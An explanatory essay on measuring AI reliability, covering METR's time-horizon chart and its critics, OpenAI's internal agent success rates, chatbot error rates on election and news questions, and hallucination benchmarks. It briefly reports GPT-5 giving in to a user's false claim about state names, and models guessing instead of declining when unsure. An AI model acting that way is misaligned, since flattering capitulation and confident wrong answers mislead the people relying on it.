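That 10-minute figure comes from extending the curve far beyond METR's data. In a note for METR (2026) on the original paper's limits, one of its main authors estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. The note adds that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit its top and bottom separately, so doing better on very long tasks may lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

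The extrapolation can go badly wrong, as it does for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extrapolating to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe of a system that programmers used all day.

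Toby Ord suggested a different curve in 2025, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 per cent horizon as its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

This calculation needs only one measurement, h. If h is 16 hours, the predicted success rate is 99 per cent for tasks that take about 14 minutes. The table compares the two curves' predictions for Mythos.

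| Time a person needs | Logistic curve | Constant chance of a fatal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 6% |

The choice of curve makes little difference for short tasks. Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 5 hours for Mythos, close to the 4 hours on METR's chart. It is much less accurate for Opus 4.5, predicting 93 minutes instead of 27. The simplest version of the model assumes that every minute of every task carries the same risk, which would give tasks of the same length about the same success rate. GPT-5's results don't fit that pattern.

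Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes a constant amount of work. On the logistic curve for Mythos, each nine also takes a roughly constant amount of progress, about three and a half doublings of the horizon, because it multiplies the odds of success by 10 or 11. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days and the curve keeps its shape, a task that AI gets right 90 per cent of the time will reach 99 per cent after about 15 months and 99.9 per cent after about two and a half years. That is quick compared with self-driving cars, but slow if AI is expected to run laboratories unsupervised in 2027.

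### Criticisms of the chart

When the Mythos result appeared, Gary Marcus complained mainly about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls a 50 per cent success rate a low bar and notes that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. He also objects that the tasks cover only software and take a day or two, whereas a real engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

METR responds to the point about reliability by saying that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects a 99 per cent horizon to follow a similar trend. This is reasonable, but METR can't measure a 99 per cent horizon. The response also doesn't answer Marcus's point about the level of reliability, because a 99 per cent horizon could double every few months and still be too short for a model to be trusted with a day's work. METR concedes in its note on limits that some work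 is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

Marcus is also right that a software horizon doesn't carry over to other work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. If that ratio still held for Mythos, its 50 per cent horizon for such tasks would be between 10 and 24 minutes. The ratio comes from older models, and the gap may have narrowed since. In the same note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

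In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further, arguing that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. He considers the tasks contrived because every task has a solution that software can score, none involves working or competing with others, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin acknowledges that METR itself listed these differences from real work. He also argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers.

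The complaint about the sample matters less for the trend in time horizons than for their length. If METR's contractors took twice as long as a typical engineer would on every task, every horizon would come out twice as long as it should, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would barely affect the long-run trend. The recent acceleration is more doubtful, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if METR systematically got their lengths wrong, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

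The unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, partly because companies can train their models on any task that software can score. METR's author writes that a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance, and that such a test is hard to build. *How to game the METR plot* adds that public documents describe many of the tasks in an important range of lengths. A company could pay contractors to write similar exercises, which would raise the model's horizon by more than its usefulness. The essay shows that this would be easy, although the newer tasks make it harder. It doesn't show that any company has done it.

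METR also has direct evidence that automatic scoring overstates AI performance. Code can pass every test and still need to be rewritten by a colleague. METR's agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Despite these problems, the chart is good evidence that AI has become far better at self-contained programming, contrary to Witkin's suggestion that it is worthless. The increase from 30 seconds to 16 hours is almost 2,000-fold, much too large to come from badly chosen contractors or a few leaked tasks. The chart is much less reliable when forecasters convert its hours into hours of someone's job. Such forecasts are also sensitive to their assumptions. According to the METR note, changing how quickly later doublings get easier in the AI Futures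 Project's model could move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### What OpenAI's staff see

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well agents do real research work. The first set, in *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September and covered January to July. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success generally rose over the period, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

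The same report announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition may allow for frequent human intervention, and it falls far short of describing a system that runs research by itself.

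In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration*, with success rates for agents working on their own. Estimated success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The rates vary even more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

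In October, the kind of task mattered more than whether it took three hours or six, which a single time horizon doesn't show. The 25 per cent is surprising, since programming is supposed to be what these models do best. One possible reason is that such code has to fit into a large existing system, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

Despite these success rates, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The median respondent in a survey of 101 research staff would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, the Russian site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). People often exaggerate in hypothetical trades, but even a much smaller figure would mean an agent is worth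 having when it fails half the time.

The value of an unreliable agent depends heavily on how fast someone can spot its mistakes. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and the researcher does the work by hand whenever it fails. If checking the agent's result takes half an hour, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves nearly a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

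### Is the gap really 33 to 41 times?

Naam combines OpenAI's data with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He finds that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He would expect these 80 per cent horizons to be 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rule of thumb that every five points on the index double the horizon. He concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart are badly misleading, and that the gap is growing.

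His benchmark figures are projections, and multiplying back from the gaps puts them at roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. He gives Mythos an 80 per cent horizon of four hours, which would shrink the gaps to 15 and 27 times. That comparison probably understates the gaps, because the models that OpenAI's staff used in October were newer than Mythos and would probably have longer horizons.

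Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. A researcher who knows the project might do the same work in a fraction of the time. Naam reports estimates that this difference could account for as much as a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of about three or four times unexplained. The true correction could be much smaller, because ten is the top of the range and OpenAI's times are themselves estimates.

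Vague instructions explain some of the failures. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. That adjustment is fair for measuring pure ability, but it may be too generous for judging whether AI can replace a researcher, since working out what a colleague meant is part of the job, and a good employee asks when a request makes no sense. The latest models may have got worse at interpreting requests. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

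Staff also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. If researchers now give agents harder work than they did in March, the success rates understate the progress. But researchers probably keep tasks for themselves when they expect an agent to fail, which makes the rates higher than they would be across the whole job. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

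OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check on Naam's claim that the gap is growing. If we treat the groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to about 17 minutes. The 80 per cent estimates are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it, but October's is close to the figure Naam reached by another method.

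So Naam seems to be right about 80 per cent success, although the same data show rapid progress at 50 per cent. The gap is also smaller at 50 per cent. If Mythos's curve keeps its shape, the projected nine hours at 80 per cent corresponds to about 35 hours at 50 per cent, which is 15 times OpenAI's 2 hours 20 minutes. Slow, newly arrived contractors could explain most of that gap, but not the 33-fold gap at 80 per cent. OpenAI's agents have become much more likely to complete a long task without becoming much more reliable on short ones, the opposite of what METR expects from the similar trends in its own data. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder short tasks.

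Naam also complains that Anthropic has released much less of this data than OpenAI. The complaint is fair, because METR judged Anthropic's research to be accelerating most clearly, yet outsiders have no comparable record of how often its agents succeed.

### Studies of AI at work

A task success rate still doesn't measure how much more people get done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that comes closer to measuring that. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. That is a big gain from changing models, but the experiment tested only one task with an obvious measure of success, the kind on which AI does best,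 and didn't include people working without AI.

Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks come from one research organisation, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but Epoch knows what good work on them looks like and has no obvious reason to play down AI. The result fits METR's finding that agents score lower when people judge the whole piece of work. The models may still have been useful, since an assistant can fall short of an employee's standard and still save the employee time.

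## How often do consumer AI products fail?

Epoch's staff could tell that the models' work fell short because they do the same work. Someone who asks a chatbot how to register to vote usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Widely shared screenshots of absurd answers don't show how often a product fails. In 2026 several groups measured this, mostly with questions about elections. The share of answers with factual errors ranged from about 5 to 36 per cent, depending on the questions and what the testers counted as an error.

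### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the launch broadcast, Sam Altman said using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". The same day, users began asking it which US states have the letter R in their names.

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* describes asking GPT-5, on ChatGPT's free plan, which U.S. states have an R in their names. GPT-5 gave the right number, 21, but wrongly listed Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. When the reporter falsely insisted that Vermont has no R, the chatbot resisted once and then agreed. It immediately accepted the same false claim about Oregon, but never accepted that Alaska has an R. Competing models miscounted, with xAI's Grok finding 24 states, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 34 and the more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro 40.

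These mistakes were fair grounds for criticising a product that Altman had just advertised as an expert in everything. But a few conversations aren't enough to measure an error rate, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. A correct list from one of today's models wouldn't prove much either, because the question became well known in 2025 and a company could easily have trained its models on it. OpenAI's own tests gave a more useful number at the time. In those tests, GPT-5 could still hallucinate about 10 per cent of the time, according to a Mashable report that Gizmodo cites.

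### Why viral failures don't reveal the error rate

A service that gives a billion answers a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong would produce 10,000 errors a day, enough to fill social media. If it were ten times as reliable, it would still produce 1,000 errors a day, more than anyone would read. If it got one answer in ten wrong, it would produce 100 million, but people would share only the funniest, and a reader's feed would look much the same. The number of viral failures therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate.

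Viral failures also misrepresent the kinds of errors that products make. People share mistakes that anyone can spot, such as including Minnesota in a list of states whose names contain an R. A wrong registration deadline is harder to spot, and a user who is given a date a week too late may not notice until the real deadline has passed. Launch demonstrations have the opposite bias, because companies choose examples that work.

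A tester who wants a rate has to choose the questions in advance and count every answer, including the dull correct ones.

### Election questions

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of this kind. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on one conducted for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. The test covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. In October, 13.9 per cent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that errors in 5.9 per cent of answers could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1 per cent of answers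 contained a clear factual error.

On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every product got the same number of these questions, the other four products were wrong about 7 per cent of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave a voter in Michigan's 4th congressional district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

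Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from the developer interface with those on the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

In June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, had run a test with a more detailed published method. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked the free default models of six companies 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, with web search on. They wrote the correct answers beforehand from official sources. Of the 900 answers in English, 71 per cent were accurate and complete, 12 per cent were inaccurate or outdated, and 16 per cent were accurate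 but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or a required step.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 per cent. The models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta did so between 61 and 66 per cent of the time. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, accurate and complete answers fell to 55 per cent overall, and every model did worse than in English. The models were much better at resisting false claims. When the testers asked leading questions about topics such as rigged voting machines, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4 per cent of the time.

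The models would probably have made fewer errors across the whole country, because ISD chose states partly for recent changes in election law and past controversies. ISD asked each question only once, and tested every company's models except Meta's through developer interfaces. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that differences between the models are therefore only indicative.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots a harder task in the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Using addresses in every US county, the chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides to the races and candidates on the ballot. Every address has a race for the House of Representatives, but 48 per cent of the guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of those that did, 22 per cent named the wrong one. So about 41 per cent of all the guides named the right district,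 and about 11 per cent named the wrong one, which would have led voters to study candidates they couldn't vote for.

Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district, so a low error rate does not show that a product is helpful. Claude came near the bottom in all three tests, so the method of any one test probably does not fully explain its poor results.

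The Post traced some of the errors to the websites the chatbots had searched. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected it. Web search gives a chatbot newer information than its training does, but the chatbot can also repeat errors from the sites it finds, including errors made by other AI systems. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the Post contacted the company. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information.

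These rates don't apply to chatbots' answers in general. American voting rules are hard for a system trained on old text because they differ by state and sometimes by county, and they change between elections. The tests also compare chatbots' answers with official rules rather than with what voters would have found without AI, and a voter searching the web can land on the same faulty website.

### News answers and search summaries

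The definition of an error matters even more in tests on news. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a study that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other subjects. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90 per cent of the same answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The 36 per cent figure is the relevant measure of how often chatbots state falsehoods, though it counts a long answer with one wrong detail as a failure.

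*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, found a similar gap. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, counting missing or misleading sources as problems, and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent.

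Good sourcing isn't a reliable sign of an accurate answer. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. ISD found no clear relationship between the kinds of sources a model cited and whether its answer was right.

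Many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot, in the summaries that search engines put above their results. ISD cites a survey in which 60 per cent of Americans said they read them. These summaries are hard to track because companies can change them during a study. States United, a nonprofit that works on US elections, tested Google's AI answers and ChatGPT on common voter questions. Its *AI and Elections* reports that Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links on about 2 February 2026, more often for election questions than for others. A list of links can't state a wrong deadline, so Google's error rate could fall without its AI getting better at answering.

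### What a 59 per cent hallucination rate means

The most frequently repeated measurement covers models rather than finished products. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. Each is meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The models can't search the web and are told that declining to answer is better than being wrong. Another AI model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

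The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

This hallucination rate measures how often a model guessed wrongly on the questions it failed to answer correctly, not how often it was wrong overall. A model that answered 95 per cent of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, though only one answer in 20 would be wrong.

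In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, gave GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting a hallucination rate of 59 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 50 per cent in late October. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together the two figures imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65 per cent of all the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about 17 per cent. It answered the other 17 per cent or so wrongly, so a hallucination rate of 50 per cent meant a wrong answer to about one question in six on a test designed to be difficult.

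Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of any leading model, 4 per cent. But its net score was not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It declined most of the rest. Argon is safer for someone who would act on a wrong answer without checking it, but Opus 5.5 is more useful for someone who can check.

Net scores are easy to misread too, because a model can lose points by declining questions as well as by answering them wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, and it lost most of its points by declining. Its hallucination rate of 11 per cent implies that it answered only about 5 per cent of the questions wrongly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) read the score instead as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information.

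These percentages do not apply to everyday use. Most people ask easier questions, and a chatbot can often look up the answer. But users usually don't tell it not to answer when it is unsure.

### Are the products improving?

Models have improved quickly on AA-Omniscience. The table shows the most accurate model at four dates. The first row is from Jackson and colleagues, the second from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the last two from Artificial Analysis' spring and autumn leaderboards. The shares of wrong answers and the last two hallucination rates are calculated from the published scores.

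| Date | Most accurate model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | GPT-5 (tied with Grok 4) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Later that month | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

The share of wrong answers fell by more than half in about a year. The improvement is probably larger than that, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Until the spring, nearly all the gain came from models answering more questions correctly. When they couldn't, they were still about as likely to guess instead of declining to answer.

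Guessing has not fallen steadily at every company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate rose from 81 per cent for GPT-5 to 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent, but the questions had changed by then, so it is uncertain whether guessing increased. Google's rate fell from 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to about 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then to 4 per cent for Argon. Such large differences between models of similar strength suggest that companies can do a lot to reduce guessing if they choose to.

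The evidence of improvement is weaker for election answers. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers tested five models at a workshop at Columbia University and judged more than half of the answers inaccurate (AP, *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections*, 2024). Meta's Llama 2 wrongly answered that Californians could vote by text message (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). The 2026 rates of 12 and 14 per cent are far lower, but different people chose the questions and judged the answers, so nobody can tell how much of the fall is real. States United also reports that accuracy has improved, though it still finds the answers incomplete and inconsistent. The Post's and ISD's results each come from a single round of testing, so they cannot show a trend.

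A lower error rate may not protect users much if it makes them less careful. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people might stop checking altogether once AI is right often enough. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch four errors in five, so 2 per cent of its answers mislead them. If the error rate halves but the users, now more trusting, catch only two errors in five, that share rises to 3 per cent.

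## Do consumer products show what the strongest systems can do?

ISD put its election questions to the free default models, which are not the companies' best. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that much of the disagreement about AI arises because some people judge it by free or outdated products while others use paid coding agents.

### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy's first group tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. He was thinking of viral videos in which the voice mode got the car wash question wrong. His second group pays for agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them for programming, mathematics or research. They can watch an agent spend an hour reorganising a large program. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he thinks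 the two groups are talking past each other.

Karpathy's second point is that even people who pay for the best models get much less improvement in search, writing and advice than in technical work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes his two reasons: software can check technical answers, which suits reinforcement learning, and businesses pay more for technical work, so AI companies put most of their staff on it. In an earlier essay, Karpathy wrote that models also lag on tasks that need common sense and knowledge of the real world.

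He later offered a rough formula, which appears in Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-written account of a talk. In it, a jump in ability is proportional to how checkable the task is, multiplied by the attention it gets in training, the available data, and its economic value. Because the factors multiply, a task near zero on one should see little progress even if the others are high. Nobody has measured the factors separately, so the formula is a hunch.

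If neglect is part of the problem, more attention should help. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday chat. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), this version's answers to financial, medical and legal questions contained factual errors about two-thirds less often than those of the older GPT-5.5 Instant. Karpathy would expect this improvement, but Sol was also a newer model, so the tuning may not be the cause.

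The second point supports the companies' claims less than the first. It implies that someone who pays for the best model and asks it for ordinary advice will see less progress than a programmer does, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers both advice and programming.

### Where products fall short of the best models

In April, Willison asked ChatGPT's voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and it answered April 2024. He concluded that it ran on a model from the time of GPT-4o, about two years old, although people tend to assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. A video of the voice mode failing the car wash question was therefore evidence about that older model.

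That example is now mostly out of date. On 8 July OpenAI replaced the default voice model with GPT-Live, which handles the conversation and passes hard questions to a stronger text model (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). That text model was GPT-5.5 at first, but since 23 September voice users have also been able to use the GPT-6 models, including Astra (Hall, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, 2026). OpenAI says virtually all voice users have moved to GPT-Live. It will retire the older modes on 11 December, though one will remain for now to run live video and screen sharing (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI to Retire Advanced and Standard Voice Options by December 11*).

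Free ChatGPT accounts still get weaker models than most paid ones. OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chat in October, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list a different model for each tier. Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan got Luna, the smallest. Most paying users got Sol, the middle one, and only the "Pro" reasoning option used Astra. Codex and Work, ChatGPT's tool for longer tasks, have separate model selections. When OpenAI began moving paid chat to GPT-6.2 Sol on 23 November, it left out the free and Go plans and didn't announce Astra for the Chat tab (Exame, *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol*, 2026).

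GPT-6.2 followed especially difficult instructions 78.1 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 62.5 per cent for GPT-6, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). But the gap between free and paid models isn't always large. In the August test of factual questions, Luna made errors 62 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol 68 per cent less often.

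Routing can also hide a stronger model from users. ChatGPT's version of GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router, software that decided whether a question needed a slower model that reasons at length (Fortune, 2025). The router broke for part of launch day, and Sam Altman wrote the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of the mistakes that users mocked on launch day may have come from the weaker model.

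In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic routing for free and Go users. Gizmodo reported that these users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose the reasoning model. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that free users' use of reasoning models rose only from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent while the router was on, and that users preferred speed to better answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. Since August 2026 free users have had a "Think" button, but they must choose to press it.

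Programmers who pay for AI tools, Karpathy's second group, can also see less than the full ability of a model. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze on the high setting. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company added notices about the setting, but most users kept the default, so Anthropic restored the high default in April.

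Anthropic also found two faults in the harness. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Later, a standing instruction to keep answers short lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 per cent. Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, so an outsider would have had little chance of telling a weak model from a badly configured one. A harness can also improve results, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

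The widest gap is between products and the models that companies keep to themselves, such as those behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. A few models are in between, such as GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that OpenAI offers only to users it approves.

### The car wash question on paid plans

These gaps don't explain every failure. In the spring of 2026, Christopher Horrocks of the University of Pennsylvania asked consumer products the car wash question: his car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away, so should he walk or drive? He started a fresh chat each time and counted only the first answer. Eight of his first 20 runs failed (Horrocks, *The Carwash Test*, 2026), as did 21 of the 51 more he ran in May (Horrocks, *The Carwash Test, Part II*). The table shows some of the results.

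| Product and setting | Date (2026) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 22 March | Wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with or without extended thinking | 22 March | Right |
| ChatGPT Plus, GPT-5.4, thinking on | 3 May | Wrong |
| ChatGPT Plus, GPT-5.5, thinking off | 3 May | Wrong |
| ChatGPT Plus, GPT-5.5, thinking on | 3 May | Right |
| Grok 4.3, Auto (2 seconds' thought) | 3 May | Wrong |
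| Grok 4.3, Expert (23 seconds' thought) | 3 May | Right |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, thinking on | 3 May | Wrong |

The results for GPT-5.5 and Grok support Karpathy's first point, since the same product gave the right answer when it reasoned for longer. GPT-5.4 is an exception, because it was a paid model with reasoning switched on and it failed in both rounds. Karpathy reported another exception in late April, when he complained that the "state-of-the-art" Claude Opus 4.7 had told him to walk (Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). Days later, Opus 4.7 answered Horrocks correctly. Karpathy and Horrocks may have worded the question differently, or the model may get it right only some of the time.

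Horrocks ran each setting once per round, so his results can't give a failure rate. A setting that is wrong half the time has an even chance of appearing in the table as right. With thinking off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word. He thinks they shared a response path, in which case the name in ChatGPT's menu doesn't reliably identify what produced the answer.

More computing time doesn't stop a model from guessing, either, since GPT-6.2 Astra was at maximum effort when it guessed so often on AA-Omniscience.

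### Companies choose what to sell

Even when a weak product explains a failure, the company chose to sell that product and how to advertise it. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as its "smartest, fastest, and most useful model yet", according to Fortune. It promoted GPT-Live with a test of "expert-level scientific reasoning", although in that test the free version relied on GPT-5.5's fast setting. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) observed that the more AI leaders promise, the more a modest release disappoints the public.

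A user who believes the advertising and gets a silly answer has a fair complaint. ChatGPT has a billion users a week, and OpenAI can't reasonably ask them to judge it by systems that nobody outside the company can test. But this complaint is about whether the product matches its description, and it could be entirely justified even if OpenAI had a far more capable model internally.

### The problem of unreleased models

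Some of the companies' best evidence comes from unreleased models, so outsiders can seldom check it. Computer-checked proofs are the main exception, but a proof doesn't show whether the model that wrote it would still make simple mistakes, such as telling someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash. Companies choose which internal results to publish and have little reason to publish embarrassing ones. The public therefore sees the failures of products but mostly the successes of internal models, which probably makes the gap between them look larger than it is.

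Other evidence comes at second hand, from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic and from anonymous employees.

Because of this secrecy, the companies' defenders can answer any failure by saying that the internal model would have done better, and outsiders can't show whether it has the same fault. The fairest course is to credit internal models only with what outsiders have verified and to treat everything else as an unverified company claim. A release allows further checks. Outsiders could measure both Astra's mathematics and its guessing once it came out in September 2026, but such checks may never happen for a model that is never released.

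### How to read a reported failure

A useful report of a failure includes the model, the tier, the reasoning setting, the tools, the number of attempts and the date. A wrong answer from a free account with reasoning off supports a complaint about that product. To support a claim about the best public AI, the failure should recur over many attempts with one of the strongest public models, at its highest reasoning setting and with its usual tools.

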